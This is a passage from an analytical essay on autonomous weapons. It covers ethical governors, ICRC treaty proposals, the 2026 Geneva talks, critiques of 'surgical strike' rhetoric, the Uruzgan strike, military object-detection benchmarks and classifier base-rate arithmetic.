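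The objection that the law of war cannot be written as code is strongest against proportionality, because legal terms such as "excessive" require a moral judgement. It is weakest against the short list of prohibitions that Galliott and Scholz proposed. A defender of governors can answer that the law of war is only part of morality and that much of it is already a list of rules. A weapon that obeyed the ban on attacking hospitals would be useful even if it could not judge when to show mercy.

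Their other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When his country goes to war with that group for a just cause, he enlists, kills only lawful targets and breaks no rule. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons either, because it does not act for reasons at all.

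Heller thinks this kind of objection treats a weapon as if it were a person. On his account, the machine carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so the reasons that matter are theirs. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range once a helicopter has dropped it, and he knows of no ethical outcry about that. Purves and his colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon is "not totally inert", because its purpose is to choose between targets as a soldier would.

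The torpedo is a fair precedent for weapons that hunt machines, but a weaker one for a weapon that picks individuals out of a crowd. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, thought that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use force against someone. Still, the three philosophers accept that if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, this might well outweigh their objection.

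### What the critics ask for

The most developed proposals come from the ICRC, which wants a treaty that combines bans with limits. In an August 2026 paper, it proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, as well as weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could be used without risking serious violations against civilians or wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons and that police would adopt them, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

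The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only those objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This makes distinction easier, because a tank does not become a civilian object again, as a bus can. It does not address proportionality, because attacking a tank parked beside a school could still cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC relies on human supervision to limit that risk, along with restrictions on a weapon's area of operation, duration and number of attacks.

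These rules would still allow many of the weapons that defenders cite. Ships could shoot down missiles automatically, and anti-tank munitions could search for armour. But the rules would prohibit the small drone that Nathan Wood imagines sending into a command centre to shoot soldiers, even if it killed fewer civilians than a bomb. Anyone who accepts his figures will think the ban leads to more deaths in that case. The ICRC would have to answer that armies would rarely meet such favourable conditions, and that a clear ban is easier to enforce than a rule with exceptions.

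Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its statement to the Geneva talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it urged states to keep draft safeguards that would let people switch a weapon off and allow only a human to change its target or mission. It was willing to leave its other demands for later negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

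### The text agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent 30 days over three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block any sentence.

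The hardest passage concerned the role of people. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons complied with international law. In the final week the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment", which separated "human" from "control".

Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon throughout an operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission and switch it on. Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of the control an army needs, which also includes controls on the equipment. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercised the control. Bangladesh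 worried that allowing people to control a weapon "indirectly" could reduce their role to a formality, according to the United Nations transcript.

Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore resisted this stronger language because incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time for anybody to intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to requiring constant supervision of missile defence, but it has little force for a drone that spends an hour looking for trucks.

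The group's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, uses the phrase "control and human judgment". The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the text requires such control and judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hours before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance but wants each state to choose its own methods.

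The text requires human judgement for compliance with the law, which is closer to Asaro's position than to Heller's, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could ever make the judgement itself. It is also loose enough for a state to argue that a commander's judgement before launch is enough.

States gave up a good deal to reach consensus. The December draft said that they should refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair removed the corresponding paragraph on 3 September. He explained in a United Nations session that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes further losses to the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States.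 The final version does not mention ethical considerations, design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The last four matter most for the argument about code. A commander has to be able to predict a weapon's effects before using it, which is hardest when its software has learned from examples. By the chair's account, the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement keeps part of the idea but is less specific about how the software itself must work.

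### The November conference

The September report went to a five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. By then 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding treaty. These included 70 of the Convention's parties, a majority but not the consensus its rules require. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

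Governmental experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before, and it repeated its demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

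## The case that surgical strikes are a myth

Some critics, most of them scholars of politics and technology, object to the way governments talk about bombing. The word "surgical" compares an air strike to an operation, in which a surgeon removes diseased tissue, leaves healthy tissue alone and acts for the patient's good. The critics think air strikes rarely resemble this, and that calling one "surgical" makes people more willing to accept the deaths it causes.

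### How bombing became "surgical"

*What Comes After Trump's 'Surgical Strikes'?* (Ferguson, 2025) reports that the columnist William Safire traced the phrase "surgical strike" to a November 1971 article by Richard Barnet in Harper's Magazine and took it for left-wing satire. Barnet complained that officials used the phrase when aircraft sprayed peasants with 8,000 bullets a minute. But if officials already used it, Barnet can't have invented it. Theodore Sorensen, a former adviser to President Kennedy, wrote in 1965 that a "surgical" strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba had at first appealed to almost everyone who considered it.

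The wish to bomb precisely is older than the phrase "surgical strike". In *War in moderation*, L'Homme and Perez describe the American doctrine of the 1930s, which aimed to do the most damage to militarily important targets and treated lower civilian harm as a secondary benefit. They say American officials began to stress protecting civilians during the Vietnam War, when television was making the public less tolerant of the killing.

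The language of surgical strikes took hold in the 1991 Gulf War. At a briefing that January, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, showed reporters a video of a bomb hitting a bridge moments after a car had crossed it, and called the driver the luckiest man in Iraq. Guided weapons made up only 8 per cent of the munitions that American forces used, according to Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, but viewers could easily have concluded that most of the bombs fell like the one in the video. DW's *'Targeted airstrikes' in history* (2014) puts the total weight of bombs dropped at 88,500 tons.

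Guided weapons rose to 29 per cent of NATO's munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and 68 per cent of munitions in Iraq in 2003, so the complaint that the videos were unrepresentative was much stronger in 1991 than in 2003. Whatever the share of guided weapons, accurate bombs can still kill civilians when planners misidentify the target. In February 1991 two laser-guided bombs accurately hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which American planners believed was a military command post, and killed hundreds of civilians who were sleeping there.

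Drones gave officials a new use for the metaphor. In a 2012 speech John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, compared a member of al-Qaeda to a tumour that a drone could remove while limiting damage to the surrounding tissue. Vice President Vance called the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 "a very surgical strike". Governments can drop this language when it doesn't suit them. L'Homme and Perez point out that on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack, an Israeli army spokesman said the priority in Gaza was destruction, not precision. By December a spokeswoman for the prime minister described Israel's conduct as the gold standard of urban warfare.

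### Suchman on accuracy

*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (Suchman, 2020) gives the fullest version of the critique. Suchman argues that accuracy is a relation between a weapon and its designated target. Whether the target is legitimate depends on who or what it is, and somebody has to judge that before firing. Better guidance reduces misses but does not prevent mistaken identifications. Officials who cite accuracy when asked about civilian deaths therefore do not answer the question. Suchman credits this observation to Chamayou in a later essay, *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025).

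She also argues that identifying targets became less reliable while weapon guidance improved. In wars against groups without uniforms, she writes, American forces came to rely on ethnic and behavioural profiles and on a person's association with suspects. They also stretched the idea of an "imminent threat" until it no longer required evidence of a planned attack. She cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015 and could identify only 52 as high-profile targets. Most of the others were neither identified as civilians nor known to be senior militants. Many may have been ordinary fighters, so the figures are better evidence of how little anyone knew about the dead than of how many were civilians.

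The logical part of her argument is correct, and no test of a missile could refute it, but it doesn't show how often officials make the mistake. Brennan made it in the same 2012 speech, when he moved from how precisely drones strike to how well they let Americans "distinguish" a terrorist from innocent civilians. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who launched the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, avoided it in 2021, when he said that misidentification was the biggest cause of mistaken attacks. He said the idea that AI would improve identification was a hypothesis still to be proven, and called pursuing it a "moral imperative".

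Suchman needs a different argument against Work, and she bases it on the labelled examples that such software learns from. Project Maven's staff sorted 150,000 images into 38 categories, and one of the objects they reportedly wanted to find was an "ISIS pickup truck". A program trained on such labels learns which trucks analysts call ISIS trucks. If the analysts are wrong about who drives them, the program will repeat their mistake faster than they would.

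Unlike Suchman's logical point, this factual claim could be tested. Investigators would have to find out who had been in a large number of trucks, then check whether the software or experienced analysts had labelled them more accurately. If the software did better, Suchman would be wrong to say that "there is no technological solution to this problem". Armies rarely collect such evidence. The journalist Azmat Khan studied more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes on Islamic State and found repeated failures to investigate on the ground. Without such investigations, an army can't learn from its mistakes or train software on accurate data.

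Suchman's own evidence about software is weaker. In a short essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, she cites an investigation of crime-prediction software in which fewer than 1 per cent of predictions matched reported crimes. But forecasting a crime is much harder than recognising a tank in a photograph. It is more comparable to trying to identify militants by their habits, which some software does.

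The computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised American plans for missile defence in the 1980s, is a better precedent for her argument. In her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she recalls his distinction between software that meets its specification and software whose specification fits the conditions of real use. Simulated tests can establish that software meets its specification but not that the specification fits a war, a question Arkin's simulations also left open.

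### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010 three vehicles were crossing the mountains on the edge of Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. American special forces were operating in a nearby village. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), Americans watched the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe. They included a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida and an aircrew overhead.

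Then two army helicopters fired on the vehicles. Everyone in them was a civilian. Suchman puts the death toll at 23, and the army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead. But the geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, says the exact toll is still unclear. Twelve others survived and received emergency treatment in military hospitals.

During those hours the travellers spread out blankets and prayed. Mother Jones (2011) quotes the drone's camera operator, who by then was sure they were Taliban: "Praying? I mean, seriously, that's what they do." Almost any group of Afghan travellers might have prayed that morning, so the prayers were almost no evidence that these travellers were Taliban, but he counted them as confirmation because he had already made up his mind.

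The investigating general, Timothy McHale, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). One of his investigators found 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed set on confirming a good target, and 13 where they altered the analysts' assessments to match. The crew's commanding officer objected that they had made these remarks only over their own intercom, and that the controller on the ground had been the first to lean towards a strike. Gregory thinks both sides were partly right, because others had already decided that the convoy was a threat and the crew then made it seem a greater one.

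The unit in Florida doubled up every position as it tried to follow several vehicles and dozens of people, but according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the extra staff could not widen the analysts' narrow field of view. Suchman quotes Lauren Wilcox, a feminist scholar of security, who argues that a clearer picture is unlikely to correct observers who already feel that the people in it are dangerous.

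Uruzgan illustrates Suchman's distinction well, since better missiles would only have hit the wrong people more reliably. It gives weaker support to her view that technology can't help with identification, because the investigators found that people had pushed aside contrary information that was available to them. Arkin blames the same behavior, which he calls scenario fulfilment, for the Vincennes disaster, and he could reasonably cite Uruzgan as a reason to want a calmer, automated observer. But somebody would have to train that observer, and if the examples came from crews like this one, the software might learn to classify men who pray beside a truck as Taliban.

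### When care makes killing easier

Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, argued in a 2011 article, *Targeting: Precision and the Production of Ethics*, that precise weapons make Western bombing appear ethical. If an air force can choose exactly what it hits, people may treat its care in aiming as proof that the war is humane, and ask less about who still dies or whether the war should be fought. E-International Relations' *'Drone Vision'* quotes the article's opening, where she points out that some of the damage in war is "very much intended". A more accurate bomb does the intended damage more reliably, but it does not necessarily do less damage.

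Her claim about language depends on how the word "surgical" affects audiences. To test this, researchers could describe the same strike, with the same expected deaths, to two groups of people and call it "surgical" for only one of them. If both groups approved equally often, the word would have little effect on approval. The expected deaths would need to match because people may prefer precise strikes simply because they expect fewer deaths, which is a good reason to approve. L'Homme and Perez also raise the possibility that the rhetoric could lower the threshold for using force at all. Testing this properly would require comparing decisions to go to war, which have many other causes.

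Officials often defend a harmful act by comparing it with something worse. In *The Least of All Possible Evils* (2011), Eyal Weizman, an architect who founded the research group Forensic Architecture, argues that this turns a question about whether to kill civilians into one about how many. He also warns that people tolerate a milder form of violence more easily and so use it more often, until the total harm exceeds that of the harsher form. For example, if a new method kills two civilians in each attack where the old one killed ten, it kills more civilians overall once an air force uses it more than five times as often.

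L'Homme and Perez give the example of a threshold of 30 civilian deaths that the American military set in 2003 for strikes in Iraq. Such a threshold only decides who must approve a strike, so a phrase they quote, that pilots "could kill up to 29 Iraqi civilians" for one important target, is legally wrong. But planners may come to treat the number as an allowance. A planner whose estimate is 34 might choose a smaller bomb, bring the estimate down to 29 and stop looking for ways to reduce it further. The threshold would then have saved five people but also helped to make the other 29 deaths routine.

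Weizman's objection is partly moral, and data will not persuade someone who believes it is always wrong to trade lives in this way. But the prediction that milder methods lead to more killing is an empirical claim. Records from targeting staff could count against it if they showed that estimates regularly led commanders to cancel or shrink attacks, and that the number of attacks did not rise to make up the difference. Refusing to estimate casualties does not protect anybody either, because an air force that drops the same bomb still kills the same people and learns less about the harm.

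In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic challenge Arkin's idea that dispassion makes killing more humane. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic, carried out by people who sorted victims into categories and killed them as a matter of procedure. They argue that autonomous weapons encourage the same habits, because attackers come to value the people they target less and lose the practice of making moral decisions themselves.

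Part of this argument is a moral claim that killing people by procedure wrongs them even if each of them is a lawful target. The rest is a psychological claim that procedure erodes judgement, which could be false. There would be less reason to believe it if crews using automated systems rejected doubtful targets as often as other crews did. The historical examples also need care, because systematic killers in genocides set out to destroy civilians, whereas a governor's designers want to protect them. That difference matters a great deal, although a procedure for sorting people can outlast its designers' intentions.

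Schwarz's chapter in the book edited by Bächle and Bareis examines how philosophers defend such weapons. Eric Riesen argued in 2022 that commanders should choose means that spare their own personnel lethal, moral and psychological risk, as long as this doesn't violate justice or make the world worse. To deal with unforeseen harm, he borrows the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. He holds the regulator or engineer responsible when a weapon fails within set limits, and the user responsible for using it outside them. He accepts a small remainder of harm for which nobody is to blame.

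Schwarz objects that this treats responsibility for killing as a hazard to the killer and draws attention away from the people killed. She makes the same complaint about a 2022 paper by Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that armies should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons because machines can't be traumatised by an order to kill. Civilians under attack can be traumatised too, whether a person or a machine is firing. Riesen's conditions about justice could in principle protect them, but Schwarz points out that it's unclear how anyone would measure what makes the world worse.

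### A death that passed every test

These criticisms apply quite directly to an ethical governor. Suppose Arkin's prototype had been in control of the weapons at Uruzgan, with a certainty threshold of 0.95. The system takes the crew's mistaken beliefs as data and records each passenger as a combatant with a certainty of 0.97. No hospital or monument is near the road, so no prohibition applies. The order to engage enemy convoys creates the obligation to attack. Because the system has labelled all the civilians as combatants, it estimates no collateral damage, and the governor permits the attack.

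After an attack, the ethical governor's log would show that the attack passed every test. This means only that the software found no breach of its coded rules, given the facts it received. A spokesman could easily present the log as a finding that the deaths were justified, and an officer with doubts might find it harder to object once the software had cleared the shot. No army is known to have used such a governor in combat, so this is a prediction about how people would behave. It would be wrong if investigators checked the facts the software had relied on, and if armies compensated families and disciplined officers as readily as they do now.

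Uruzgan is also a reason to want the governor's log. McHale's team could show how the crew had distorted the evidence because the military had recorded the crew's conversations, and the public learned the details because the Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript. A log of who supplied the label "combatant", and with what certainty, would give the next investigator a starting point. But the public would need access to it, and Gregory notes that the American government later severely restricted what it released about drone strikes.

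This criticism applies less to the software that Galliott and Scholz propose. It can abort an attack but never approves one, so nobody could truthfully say that it had authorised the strike on the convoy.

### What defenders can reply

Accuracy saves people, even though the critics are right that it is not the same as legitimacy. If the target is a real ammunition depot, a bomb that hits it is far better for the family next door than one that hits their house. This is consistent with Suchman's argument, though her emphasis on identification makes it easy to forget. Misleading talk about a technology doesn't show that the technology fails, just as exaggerated advertising for a drug doesn't show that the drug has no effect. The word "surgical" can also describe an aim. Mets uses it this way in *The Long Search for a Surgical Strike*, an American military study of guided bombs, and the word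 "search" in the title implies that nobody has yet achieved such a strike.

Defenders also argue that without precise weapons, a government determined to fight may use unguided bombs, which would kill more of the people near each target. Critics who worry that precision makes war too easy tend to assume that governments would otherwise hold back, which is only sometimes true. People can also die when governments hold back. Dunlap, in *Clever or Clueless?*, a chapter on debates about the rules of bombing, begins with the Libyan war of 2011, when government tanks and artillery were firing into the besieged city of Misurata until air strikes forced them back. A critic of that bombing has to consider what would have happened to the city without it. The example supports using air power to stop an attack on a city, where the targets were easy to recognise, but it offers little support for killing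 suspects based on their pattern of behaviour.

Claiming precision can even make an army easier to hold to account. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and an army that advertises that it can watch a road for hours and hit a single vehicle has few excuses for not checking who is inside. The legal article *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* lists precautions and proportionality among the areas of law that precise weapons affect most. Five months before the Uruzgan strike, Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces in Afghanistan, told his officers that "we need to know what we are hitting". He ordered an investigation within hours of learning that civilians were among the strike's casualties, and he later punished six American officers.

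## Can a machine tell who may be attacked?

The Americans who watched the convoy at Uruzgan misidentified everyone in it. An ethical governor could have prevented that mistake only if its perception software had identified the passengers better than the Americans did. Arkin's team assumed that such software would exist. That assumption is more realistic for a tank, which has a distinctive shape, than for a man who carries shells for the enemy and may look exactly like his neighbours.

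### Tanks and trucks

The public evidence is best for vehicles. In a typical test, a program called a detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names the object. Researchers compare its boxes with ones people drew and calculate a score from 0 to 100, called average precision. The score falls if the detector misses objects, draws boxes around nothing or gives objects the wrong names. A score of 87 therefore doesn't mean the detector is right 87 per cent of the time.

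Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8 on 303 pictures of vehicles under branches, nets or other camouflage. Most of the camouflaged pictures were close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was identifying its type. Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs with image-editing AI raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss.

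These are respectable results from 24 photographs of each vehicle, and an army with thousands of photographs would probably do better. But all 15 types were military, so the test did not measure how often the software would mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The scoring also penalized detectors for confusing two kinds of tank, an error that would not endanger a civilian.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors that had no military training. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway, which they had kept private so that no public model could have learned from them. The best detector scored 29.3 on a measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn box by at least half. On a stricter measure that also rewards closer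 overlaps, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air (those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels).

Some of the low scores make the problem look worse than it is. The detectors sometimes left a tank's gun barrel outside the box, an error that would hardly affect a missile strike. If the barrel accounts for three of a tank's ten metres, a box around the hull alone overlaps the full box by only about 70 per cent, so it fails any test that requires more overlap. But the researchers put tanks, buses and cars into a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

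### People, weapons and surrender

Software can find a person at close range fairly well. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, large images of people were the only category in which any detector passed 60 on the stricter score. Deciding whether the person is a lawful target is much harder. In a war between states, that decision depends mostly on the uniform, and Nathan Wood writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. There appears to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 of how often they do this correctly from a drone at dusk when the uniform is muddy.

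There is also little evidence on how well software recognises weapons in people's hands. In a pilot study, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023) reported that AI vision sometimes fails when a weapon is painted an unusual colour. Soldiers do paint their rifles for camouflage, so the software would sometimes miss fighters. The opposite error, mistaking a tool or a camera for a gun, can kill civilians, and armies have not published how often their software makes it.

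Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognising surrender is hard for robots, but Nathan Wood says that some existing weapons can already do it. Nobody appears to have published an error rate, so neither side can settle the argument with data.

A useful test would include a soldier with a broken arm who can raise only the other one, and a soldier who surrenders while the man beside him keeps shooting. It would include footage of some of them from directly overhead, where raised hands barely change a person's outline. Wounded soldiers would need a separate test, because many cannot make any signal.

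No comparable public test seems to exist for civilians who take a direct part in fighting, and it is hard to see how anyone would build one from photographs. These civilians are lawful targets only while they take part, and a single picture does not show where a man is carrying a crate or whether he put down a rifle an hour ago. Researchers could stage scenes with actors, but the software might then learn how actors behave instead of how people behave in war.

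Face recognition could supply a name instead. The American company Clearview AI, which claims to have collected 2 billion images from Russian social media, has offered its system to Ukraine. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe the system's overall reliability as unclear. Even a correct match would establish only who a man is, not whether he has left the army.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

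Even software with a low error rate can flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and a classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28 per cent, are fighters.

In general, the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

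s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where *s* is the share of fighters the software flags, *f* the share of civilians it flags by mistake, and *b* the share of fighters in the population. If the same classifier watches a trench system with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, it flags 931 soldiers and one civilian. The software has not changed, but it would be far less dangerous in the trenches than in the town. This supports Arkin's later view that autonomous weapons should stay out of counter-insurgency.

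Raising the certainty threshold reduces the number of civilians flagged but lets more fighters go. These invented figures show the trade for the same town, with the results rounded to whole people:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 95% of fighters, 5% of civilians) | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
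| High (flags 70% of fighters, 0.5% of civilians) | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% |
| Very high (flags 40% of fighters, 0.1% of civilians) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 44 civilians and misses five more fighters. The next step up spares only four more civilians and misses another six fighters. Those fighters may go on to kill people, including civilians, so the strictest setting isn't necessarily the most humane. The software cannot choose between these settings, and the law does not specify a percentage.

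Arkin's certainty value, λ, has a related problem. Suppose engineers train the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. A certainty of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the person is a fighter. In the town, civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so the odds become 19 to 49, a 28 per cent chance again. A governor with a threshold of 0.95 would still let the robot fire. To be 95 per cent sure in this town, its operators would have to set the threshold at about 0.999. They could calculate that threshold only if they knew roughly how many fighters lived there.

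Arkin's robot could fly round for a second look. If errors in the two looks were independent and the robot flagged only people it identified as fighters both times, it would flag 18 fighters and only two or three civilians. But a man with a camera tripod on his shoulder may look like a man with a rocket launcher from both sides, and the same software is likely to make the same mistake twice. A different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted radio message, would usually help more than a second look.

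The arithmetic also applies to human analysts. A team that was right 95 per cent of the time would also flag 49 civilians if it judged everyone in the town. But analysts rarely have time to judge everyone, whereas software can screen a whole population, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did in Gaza.

### From the test to the battlefield

A detector learns whatever features best separate the pictures in its training set, which may not be the ones its designers intended. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, describes submarine software that cannot classify a boat as military or non-military. A heat map of the image shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, and the operator can then see that it is a fishing boat. The example is a design sketch, not an experiment, but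 it shows why a certainty value is more useful when someone can check what produced it, and an autonomous weapon in flight has no operator to do so.

New surroundings can lower a detector's score even if nobody is trying to fool the software. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese towns. The best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial videos but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground videos. All the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos from snowy Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the place.

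Researchers often simulate difficult conditions because they lack real pictures of them. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) found that an existing set of military drone images left out many real situations, and they simulated poor visibility. This is better than testing only in daylight, but the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real night.

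Stein and colleagues encountered this difficulty with multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Their image editor could not depict it accurately, and when they trained the detector on the editor's first images, its score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. After they refined the editor with 14 real examples, the score rose to between 76.5 and 79.8, depending on how many artificial images they used. An army may therefore need real pictures of the enemy's newest camouflage before its software can detect the vehicles it hides, and the enemy can change the camouflage again.

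People under attack also adapt. According to Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), residents of Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine have put plastic covers beside propane tanks to confuse the image recognition in Russian drones. Nobody has reported whether the covers work. Even if they protect the tanks, a drone that fails to recognize its target and has no instruction to abort could hit something else.

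The biggest problem is that armies often do not learn after an attack whether the people they hit were lawful targets. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) introduces a test set of 18,421 frames from war videos on Telegram, X and YouTube. A person watching such a video can label a vehicle as a military truck from its shape, but cannot see whether the driver is a soldier or a farmer who has taken it to escape.

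Suppose an army attacks all 68 people flagged in the town and records each of the dead as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise. Its records will show 68 successes. If engineers then retrain the software on those records, it will learn to classify people like the 49 civilians as fighters.

### What a weapon review would need to see

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a defence of such weapons in a military ethics journal, argues that no single number can describe a weapon's reliability, because it depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps the sand out may get better results in the desert than a novice does indoors.

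An average can hide these differences. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 99 per cent of the time in open desert and 80 per cent of the time in a town. If nine-tenths of the tests take place in the desert, its overall score is 97.1 per cent. A commander who relied on that figure in a town would expect about three errors in every 100 vehicles, but the software would make about 20.

The article adds that some bad results are the user's fault. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source within its field of view and cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a commander fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, it has worked as designed. This is a good reason to blame the commander, but the comparison with a rifle is limited because a soldier notices at once when a rifle jams. If software misidentifies a man, the weapon fires normally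 and the error may never be discovered, so even a skilled user has little chance to learn from it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a new weapon must undergo legal review before anyone uses it. The paper adds that an autonomous system may have to act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside the systems of allied forces. Reviewers would therefore need to see tests with the radio jammed as well as tests in which everything works.

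They would also need separate results for each task and setting, showing how many fighters the software missed and how many civilians it flagged. The test pictures should come from places that were not in the training data, and some should show people trying to deceive the software. The review should state where commanders may use the weapon and roughly what mix of fighters and civilians it assumes. If engineers retrain the software, the old results no longer apply and the tests have to start again.

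The tests must be large. Software that makes an error in 1 per cent of cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent trials without one (0.99³⁰⁰). Reviewers therefore need about 300 flawless trials before they can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To support the 0.1 per cent in the last row of the table, they need about 3,000. Frames from the same video are not independent, because a detector that mistakes a shovel for a rifle in one frame will probably do so in the next. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used are therefore closer to 80 independent trials than to 3,000.

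### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reported in the New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026) that nobody was piloting it. According to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. One American analyst called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

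Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, sets out the evidence. The drone, a Molniya, was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so investigators could examine stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

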